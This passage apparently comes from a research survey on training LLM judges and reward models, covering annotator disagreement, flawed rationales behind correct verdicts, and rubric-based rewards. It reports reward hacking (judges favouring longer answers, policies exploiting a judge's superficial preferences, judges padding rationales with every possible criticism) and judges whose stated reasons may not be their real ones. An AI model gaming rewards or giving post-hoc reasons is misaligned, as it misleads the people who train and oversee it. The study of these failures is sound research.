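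The type of training pair matters too. One round of training on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems raised RewardBench reasoning from 78.5% to 83.0% but left difficult chat at about 59%. Training on altered instructions for reasoning questions raised difficult chat to 70.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues used both types to train J1, which improved far more on answers that a program can check than on human votes. Judges trained on constructed pairs seem to learn to notice errors and missed instructions more than to choose between two sound answers. Noise in the human votes may also explain part of the difference in J1's gains, because it limits how much any judge can improve on them.

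### Noise and real disagreement

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have missed something, or they may want different things. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them, so many of the original disagreements probably came from oversights, although discussion can also lead people to agree without being persuaded.

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. The researchers classified samples of these pairs by hand and found that differences in taste or unclear prompts played a part in more than 75% of them. A pair could have several causes. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the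 answers were a cause in 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref example, a user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked for an explanation. The annotators disagreed about how technical the explanation should be, which they could not have resolved by looking up the physics.

Classifying the causes of annotator disagreement takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately in their classifications, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of treating the minority's labels as noise.

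Standard scalar judges do not identify pairs on which annotators disagree. In principle, a Bradley-Terry judge should give two answers similar scores when annotators split evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified these contested pairs. Their Bradley-Terry judges had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label.

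A single score also cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two between which people have strong but opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a judge to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. They divided the resulting probability distribution of the difference between two scores into ranges for a tie, a slight preference and a strong preference, and trained the judge to match the share of annotators who gave each label. Its AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 with no loss of accuracy, but it is still a weak detector. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains judges of this kind on more datasets, including 20,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference.

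Ignoring disagreement can also distort evaluation. When annotators were split between complying with a sensitive request and refusing it, a prompted language model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who deliberately chose the more cautious policy would lose points for it.

### Filtering out unreliable annotators

Most methods for finding careless annotators assume that each question has one true answer. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates the true answers and each annotator's error rates together. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true answer or guesses in their own habitual way, and estimates how often each happens. CrowdTruth scores annotators by their agreement with others and penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items.

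Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three methods of detecting spammers (MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa) on two datasets whose spammers were already known. In one, 123 people rated text for harmful content, and 15% were spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers gave opinions about their work, and 19% were spammers. The methods worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, they increasingly excluded people with unusual opinions, and the average answer moved away from that of the genuine annotators. On the survey of crowd workers, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

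Methods for detecting spammers rely on them answering at random, but most actual spammers were indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If that answer is the most common one, they appear to agree with the other annotators.

These were opinion tasks, so the 5% figure may not carry over to comparisons of answers. But it is far below the roughly 50% of annotations that the HelpSteer2 team and its contractor discarded. Discarding that many makes sense when labels are meant to express one standard, but it removes most of the evidence of genuine minority views.

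### What judges notice and what they prioritise

Language models used as judges also disagree with one another. To investigate why, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or level of detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific.

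Agreement was below average on some of the most important attributes. When models chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons. The figures also exclude two models with severe position bias and any attribute judgment that changed with the order of the answers.

Cao and colleagues then fitted attribute weights to best predict each model's overall choices. The weights differed between models but were stable for each one, so the models seem to have different priorities. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. A developer can replace these weights with ones fitted to a chosen set of labels, without retraining the model. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. It beat fine-tuning on all four models compared when using 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning was better on three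 of them when using all the labels.

The full method takes a lot of compute, because judging 87 attributes in two presentation orders requires 174 model calls per pair. New weights also cannot correct a judge model's factual errors.

### One standard or several

One argument for a shared standard is that contradictory labels can lead a judge to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Liu and colleagues found this in early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2 when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Stating in advance what each preference was about improved the labels and avoided the conflicts. *Omni-Reward* (2025) also attached a written criterion to each pair. Its annotators reached 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, but they were a small group of PhD students, and the team dropped 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree.

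*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and treats the method of combining labels as a choice about values. Ouyang and colleagues similarly acknowledged that InstructGPT was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

Each argument is strongest for a different kind of disagreement. A judge has no reason to represent the view that 7 × 8 is 54. But when people disagree about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be, using the majority label needlessly gives some users a worse answer. Stating the criterion helps here too, because one answer can be better for a beginner and another better for a physicist.

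Personalised judges try to learn such criteria from information about the user, so far with little success. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's criteria with one designed to avoid them. Human raters rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but the second kind somewhat lower. The best general judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. It had no information about the user, so it must have relied on criteria that most people share and on the difference in general quality.

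Four personalisation methods, all built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored between 49% and 68%. In two of the three subjects, the best of them did worse than Skywork's general scalar judge of the same size. The test put these methods at a disadvantage because the dataset has only one question per user, and some of them normally learn from several.

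## Does a correct verdict mean the judge reasoned correctly?

A judge can match the label on the two answers about Schrödinger's cat just by favouring the shorter one. An outcome-only reward checks only the verdict, so this judge gets the same reward as one that finds the physics error. Researchers use the term spurious correctness for a correct verdict whose rationale misses or misstates the decisive reason.

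### Luck and shortcuts

A correct choice between two answers is weak evidence of sound reasoning because a guess is right half the time. A judge that finds the decisive flaw in 50% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest is right in 75% of pairs, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. More generally, if a judge of this kind has accuracy a, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky is (1 − a)/a, because its guesses are right as often as they are wrong.

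A model is much less likely to get a mathematics problem right by luck. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a model that solves half the problems and guesses on the rest is right 50.05% of the time, and only about one correct answer in a thousand is luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers of a pairwise judge can't do this, because the judge has to choose between two answers.

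Trainers can reward the judge only when it is right in both presentation orders, as the J1 team tried. A judge that guesses at random passes that test a quarter of the time, so the share of lucky verdicts in the example falls from 33% to 20%. The test doesn't catch a shortcut such as preferring the longer answer, because it gives the same verdict in either order.

Shortcuts are also a greater danger than guessing in training. In the earlier GRPO example, six correct judgments had an advantage of 0.58 each and two wrong ones had −1.73. Suppose four of the eight judgments came from finding the flaw and four from guessing, with two of the guesses correct. The sound judgments have a combined advantage of about 2.3 and the guesses about −2.3, so training still discourages guessing. But if the longer answer wins in 75% of the training pairs, always picking it gets the same average reward as careful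 checking that is right 75% of the time.

### How often the reasons are wrong

Wang and colleagues measured how often judges give faulty rationales for correct verdicts, using HelpSteer3 pairs, which come with human explanations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's rationale with the human explanation. Among correct verdicts, the rationale failed this comparison in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

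Luck could account for much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 82.1% and 80.4% accurate on HelpSteer3, so the coin-toss formula predicts that 22% and 24% of their correct verdicts were lucky. The rest may reflect shortcuts, or valid reasons that the annotators did not mention.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, defined a rate of spurious correctness:

S-Corr = (correct verdicts whose rationale fails a check) / (all correct verdicts)

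A second model, the meta-judge, carries out the check by extracting the decisive factors from a reference rationale and looking for them in the judge's rationale. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list of advice, while the other is clinical and recommends more practice. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points has the right verdict but fails the check, because the decisive factor is empathy.

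Gemini 3 Pro was the meta-judge and also wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the explanations of three annotators. RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes have no explanations, so Gemini received the label and had to justify it. The table gives the results in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
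| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1 on Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than 6 points, while spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. Gemini 3 Pro has an advantage here because it wrote the references and checked its own rationales against them. Lai and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces spurious correctness. It did for the GPT-5, Claude and small Qwen models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher spurious correctness with reasoning on all three benchmarks (on HelpSteer3, 29.5% with reasoning and 24.9% without).

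### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues used two of these judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train separate copies of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one from another model, and the policy received a reward of 1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. To keep the policy from winning by writing longer answers, any answer much longer than the comparison answer lost automatically.

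The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Lai and colleagues attribute this to RRM-32B's higher rate of spurious correctness. If a judge prefers good answers because of their superficial features, the policy can produce those features without the quality that used to accompany them.

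Two judges are too few to establish the cause, since they also differ in size and training. Lai and colleagues therefore added five more judges and correlated benchmark scores with the average performance of the resulting policies. The correlation was only 0.37 for accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 for the fidelity score, which is the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale.

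Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. Checking rationales would have exposed one bad judge that accuracy missed, but there is little evidence that it ranks ordinary judges much better than accuracy does.

### What outcome-only training does to rationales

Lai and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in two ways. The outcome-only version received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, while the R-Align version also needed a meta-judge to approve its rationale. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to call for every judgment, so an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the meta-judge during training. The last column gives the average test score of a policy after training with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

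| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
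| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge more accurate but its rationales worse. On HelpSteer3, its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, whereas R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. Outcome-only training doesn't always make rationales worse, since the smaller judge's hardly changed. Worse rationales don't always lead to a worse policy either, since the larger outcome-only judge trained a slightly better policy than the untrained judge did.

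R-Align's policies had the highest averages at both sizes. Their gains over the starting policy came mainly from chat tests scored by language models, such as WildBench and Arena-Hard. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, every trained policy did worse than the starting one. Training with the outcome-only 8-billion-parameter judge lowered the score from 67.6% to 58.3%, and training with the R-Align judge of the same size lowered it to 64.2%.

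Other teams found the same effect on rationales. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that outcome-only training reduced the agreement between judges' reasons and human ones, and that rewarding this agreement along with the verdict reversed the decline. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that lists criteria, compares the answers on each one and then gives a verdict. Outcome-only training raised the accuracy of its final verdicts on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge picks a winner first and then adjusts its verdicts on the criteria to fit.

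### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus to the reward when the verdict is correct and the rationale makes the same main points as a human one. To choose a way of measuring this, they labelled 49 rationales by hand as correct or not. GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether each rationale was correct. Agreement rose to 86% when GPT-5 mini extracted the main points of both rationales and the researchers measured the overlap with an F1 score, which falls when the judge misses human points or adds others. Counting only the human points that the judge covered tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a judge can cover more of them by listing every possible criticism.

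Few datasets include human explanations, so RM-NLHF trains a scalar model on HelpSteer3 to predict the reward, then applies it to pairs that have only labels. Wang and colleagues found they had to keep updating this model while the judge trained, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where human explanations existed worked worse than outcome-only training.

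A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with the full method used more critical words, such as "incorrect" and "unusable", while an outcome-only judge favoured "comprehensive" and "clear". Its accuracy improved less than the paper reports. The paper gives an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks, but the individual scores average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the outcome-only judge. The effect on policies was larger. Answers from a policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and lost 39%.

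*ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested RM-NLHF as a baseline on its own mixture of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human explanations. RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher than outcome-only training on one base model and 0.2 points lower on another. This suggests that the benefit depends on the setting, though a rival team may not have tuned RM-NLHF as well as its inventors would.

Li and colleagues argue that a single number wastes most of what a human explanation contains. Their method, EnGRICH, trains one helper model to list the points that a good rationale should cover and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the bonus for a correct verdict is proportional to

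F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A rationale that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9 = 0.67. Without the wrong claim, it would score 6/8 = 0.75, so inventing reasons doesn't improve the judge's score.

The marked points also help when every judgment of a pair is wrong, a case where GRPO provides no training signal. The judge rewrites one of these judgments after seeing the marked points but not the label. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgment replaces the old one in training.

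With Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH averaged 69.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for outcome-only training. With Gemma 3 12B, it averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4%. When Li and colleagues removed the F1 bonus from the Gemma judge, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable rationales rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

### Teaching the choice of criteria

A judge may apply a criterion perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict because it chose the wrong criterion. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use annotators' reasons to correct that choice directly:

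1. The judge writes a judgment without seeing the annotator's reason.
2. The same model reads the reason and works out what it would now consider likely as the next token at each position in that judgment.
3. Training moves the judge's original probabilities towards the informed ones.

Each token thus gets its own correction, unlike in GRPO. In one example, a judge evaluating a story gave a probability of 0.83 to "originality" as its next criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable details. When given that information, the model spread its probability over alternatives including correctness and fidelity.

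At other positions, the annotator's reason makes the model more certain. For example, the phrase "difficult to read" raised the probability of "readability" to nearly 1. Hong and colleagues suspect that such positions teach the judge to memorise a particular wording, so they left out the 70% of positions where the reason most reduced entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 from 80.2% to 82.5%, while leaving out a random 70% gave 79.6%.

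Compared with outcome-only training, the selective method raised the same judge's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 74.1% to 80.5%, but lowered it on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions from 87.4% to 84.2%. This fits the method's premise, since correctness is the main criterion in mathematics and annotators' reasons add little there. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of criteria, but not whether the judge's rationales became sounder.

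Chen and colleagues supervise the individual comparisons as well. Their method, STEP-GRM, uses a separate model that sees the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's final verdict. The judge earns part of its reward by agreeing with this model on each criterion. Reference criteria written by a larger model also guide the judge during training. On HelpSteer3, the judge's verdicts on individual criteria were 65.8% accurate, compared with 54.3% after outcome-only training.

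### Ranking rationales without a reference

*Judging the Justification* drops the reference rationale and examines the argument itself. Its method, DeCert, uses language models to break a rationale into claims and give it three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the evidence supports the claims and the inferences follow.
- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the answers.
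- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores can't easily offset a serious weakness. A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63.

DeCert collects eight judgments from two models for each pair of answers. If all eight verdicts are correct, outcome-only training has no incorrect judgment to compare them with. DeCert instead pairs the best-scoring rationale with the worst, if their scores differ enough, and uses DPO to train the judge to prefer the better one. About 3,000 of its 8,000 training pairs are built this way. Adding them to outcome-only training raised both-order accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%.

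The rationales improved too. The share containing a conclusion that did not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Claims of correctness without concrete evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%, and remained common. The team also changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. After training, the Llama-based judge updated its assessment of that fact in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%.

Four of the five projects compared small judges with and without supervised rationales on RM-Bench, which none of them used for training. Each row shows the accuracy, in percent, of judges trained from the same starting model.

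| Method | Starting model | Outcome-only | With supervised rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, run by Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| STEP-GRM | Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Selective self-distillation | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.9 | 84.7 |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 |

The gains in accuracy are modest, and the methods can't be ranked because they use different data and starting models. If supervised rationales are worth the effort, it is more likely because of how the judge affects policy training than because of these gains.

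### Can the checks be trusted?

Most of these methods use one language model to check another, and the checker can be wrong. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's decisions with human ones on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales and found an F1 score of 0.90. But even a checker that approved everything would score 0.75 if 60% of the sample were sound, and Gemini approved 60% of this judge's rationales on the full benchmark. The cheaper checker used in training had an F1 score of 0.84 against Gemini's decisions on HelpSteer3, so it added errors of its own.

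The references are doubtful too, at least where Gemini 3 Pro had to justify a label it was given. Its own verdicts matched only 62.7% of the PPE labels, so it probably wrote many justifications for choices it would have rejected. R-Align's training data contain references written in the same way. Some pairs also have several good reasons for the same verdict. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail the check, which suggests that the decisive reason is usually clear. The low failure rates for GPT-5 and Claude support this better than Gemini's does, because Gemini wrote the references.

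Another weakness of the HelpSteer3 results is that many of the dataset's validation pairs also appear in its training set. Hong and colleagues found 918 word-for-word copies among the roughly 1,553 validation pairs left after they removed multilingual pairs, ties and duplicates. Lai, Wang, Chen and their colleagues all trained and tested their judges on HelpSteer3. Unless they removed the overlap, their judges may have partly memorized the reasons for those pairs. R-Align's improvement on RewardBench 2 and PPE is therefore better evidence than its larger improvement on HelpSteer3.

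A judge can argue coherently for the wrong answer, so it is not enough to check whether a rationale supports its own verdict, even though that check needs no reference. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then tested 12 judges. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human one, an automatic method could still infer the judge's verdict from 65.8% of the rationales. Human readers, who saw a sample of rationales without the questions or answers, identified the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of such cases and the human choice in only 2%. DeCert's decision-support score would also reward rationales like these if it counted unverified claims.

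Mikhailov and colleagues had one annotator label each pair, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible. Still, the rationales for these verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36% to 39% for correct verdicts. Comparing rationales with human reasons therefore provides information that checking their internal consistency does not.

Even a sound rationale may not be the reason for the verdict. A judge could choose the superposition answer because it is shorter and then write a correct paragraph about physics. This is plausible because, in earlier experiments, Con-J and SFR-Judge were almost as accurate on pairs when they gave no rationale. *Judging the Justification* acknowledges that better rationales do not prove that the judge decided for the reasons it gives. Its test with edited facts shows that the rationale responds to the evidence, but a judge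 could update its explanation and still choose by length. A more direct test would keep the physics error and change only the length of the answers. If the verdict changed while the rationale still cited physics, the judge would not be deciding for the reason it gave.

R-Align's policy training offers indirect evidence that supervising rationales changes a judge's verdicts as well as its explanations. The policy is trained only on whether its answers won or lost, so a judge can help it only through verdicts. The two trained 8-billion-parameter judges differed by at most 0.6 points in accuracy on each benchmark, yet the policy trained with the R-Align judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the other judge. The two judges' verdicts must have differed on the answers generated during policy training, which had no human labels to reveal the difference.

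## Do written criteria make a judge more reliable?

A developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply, instead of supervising the judge's reasons. The rubric replaces one broad judgment, whether an answer is good, with several narrow ones, such as whether it names the right phenomenon. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM also write criteria, but only after reading the answers, so they can produce criteria that fit a verdict they were already likely to give. In most of the methods below, the rubric exists before the judge sees the answers.

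### From criteria to a score

The usual score is a weighted average:

s = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here a is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose one answer correctly names superposition as the phenomenon behind Schrödinger's cat in a single sentence, and another describes the experiment and explains the paradox at length but names entanglement.

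| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names superposition | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Describes the experiment | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the paradox | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes at most two sentences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

If the first weight drops from 5 to 2, the scores become 3/7 = 0.43 and 4/7 = 0.57, and the wrong answer wins. The judge makes the same eight decisions in both cases, but the preference reverses once the weight falls below 3. Those decisions provide no basis for choosing the weight.

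### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train policies on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer also earns 0.9 for each mistake listed in the rubric (a "pitfall") that it avoids.

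The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers per question and learned from the rewards through GRPO.

Implicit aggregation worked best. Compared with ratings made without a rubric or reference answer, it improved the policy's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the improvement was up to 7%. The HealthBench result is weaker evidence because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

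A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the policies' scores in percent. In the first row, the judge compares the answer directly with the reference. In the second, the reference is used only to help write the rubric.

| Judge's method | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
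|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and the two together helped most. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, close to the best synthetic ones. Part of a rubric's value is therefore the knowledge it contains. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the official answer accounted for nearly all of a grading rubric's benefit and the detailed criteria only made judges slightly more consistent.

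### Learning rubrics from preference labels

Most preference data include neither criteria nor reference answers, so learned rubric methods use two models, a generator that proposes criteria and a judge that applies them.

For *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each question with its chosen and rejected answers and write a rubric of criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria were hard rules stated in the question, and others were general principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the team discarded the rubric if the verdict contradicted the preference label. They fine-tuned one model to write rubrics from the question alone and another to compare two answers using a rubric. Together, the two models form Rubric-RM.

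Rubric-RM learns by imitation, so its training never tests whether the generator's own rubrics lead to correct verdicts. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, added that test. Their judge is pointwise and scores each answer with the weighted average. After a short round of fine-tuning on OpenRubrics data, training alternates between two phases, both using GRPO:

1. The generator stays fixed while the judge learns. The judge scores each answer in a labelled pair n times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it is above the other answer's average. A score for the other answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average.
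2. The judge stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator writes n rubrics for the question, and the judge scores both answers under each one. A rubric earns 1 if the preferred answer scores higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

Comparing each score with an average makes the judge's reward less noisy. Suppose the scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, and the preferred answer's true score is higher by Δ. The probability that a score earns its reward is then

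Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If Δ equals σ, the probability is 76% for n = 1 and 83% for n = 8.

When a judge makes a yes-or-no decision on each criterion, two answers that meet the same criteria tie. Rubric-ARROW therefore replaces each decision with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the probabilities of "true" for two answers are 0.95 and 0.60, the answers score 0.90 and 0.20 on that criterion instead of 1 each. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, yes-or-no decisions had left 29% of pairs tied. From the counts that Jiang and colleagues report, using the probabilities gave an accuracy of 84%, compared with an expected 78% if coin tosses had broken the ties. The probabilities made almost no difference on IFBench, a similar test, where accuracy was 71% compared with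 an expected 70%.

The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, across ten tests of chat and instruction following. RIFL is another trained rubric judge. RM-R1 has 32 billion parameters, and Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARROW are built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| Judge | One judgment | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics to single answers | 57.3 | – |
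| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RIFL | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW, fine-tuning only | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| RM-R1, best version | 74.0 | – |

Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points to Rubric-ARROW. Jiang and colleagues compare it with Rubric-RM, which it beat by 3.0 points. It beat RIFL by only 1.4 points. Rubric-ARROW also scored within a point of a judge four times its size. The tests suit rubrics well because instructions often state their own criteria, so the advantage may not carry over to mathematics or code.

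The team also used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, which raised the model's average score on IFEval and AlpacaEval from 56.1 to 65.4. Training with four other judges, including an older scalar one from Skywork, gave averages between 61.9 and 63.6. Training with any of the five judges therefore produced most of the gain, and the choice of judge made a smaller difference.

Because the reward depends only on the outcome, the generator can be rewarded for poor criteria, such as a rubric for the cat question that contains only the two-sentence limit. The generator can also learn from wrong labels, because models rather than people chose the winners of some pairs in OpenRubrics.

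### One rule at a time or all at once

Checking ten criteria separately takes ten calls to the judge, so developers have a reason to put the whole list in one prompt. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on individual decisions about whether an answer meets a criterion, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 77.4% and 69.9%.

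This comparison probably favours separate calls, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when reading the whole list, and derived the labels from a second look at those criteria. When people checked 160 of the labels, they agreed with 85%. On the benchmark's harder half, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, barely better than guessing, and o3 scored 84.8%, though o3 had helped to produce the labels.

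*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict on a criterion changes when other criteria are listed with it. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, and only 36% of conversations kept all their verdicts. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance does not explain the changes.

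Liao, Nadeem and colleagues studied the problem in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification for its models. In one of their examples, an answer tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw the same rule among all 57.

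If breaking any rule breaks the whole set, the verdict on the set should equal the most severe verdict on a single rule. Liao and colleagues count a case as inconsistent when

Y(set) ≠ max(Y(rule 1), Y(rule 2), …, Y(rule 57))

where Y is 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. They tested six judges on 500 conversations. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Nearly all the significant changes went the same way, with the judge more lenient towards a rule when it appeared in the full set. Some of the affected rules were matters of style, such as "Be warm", but others were meant as firm limits, including one about preventing imminent harm.

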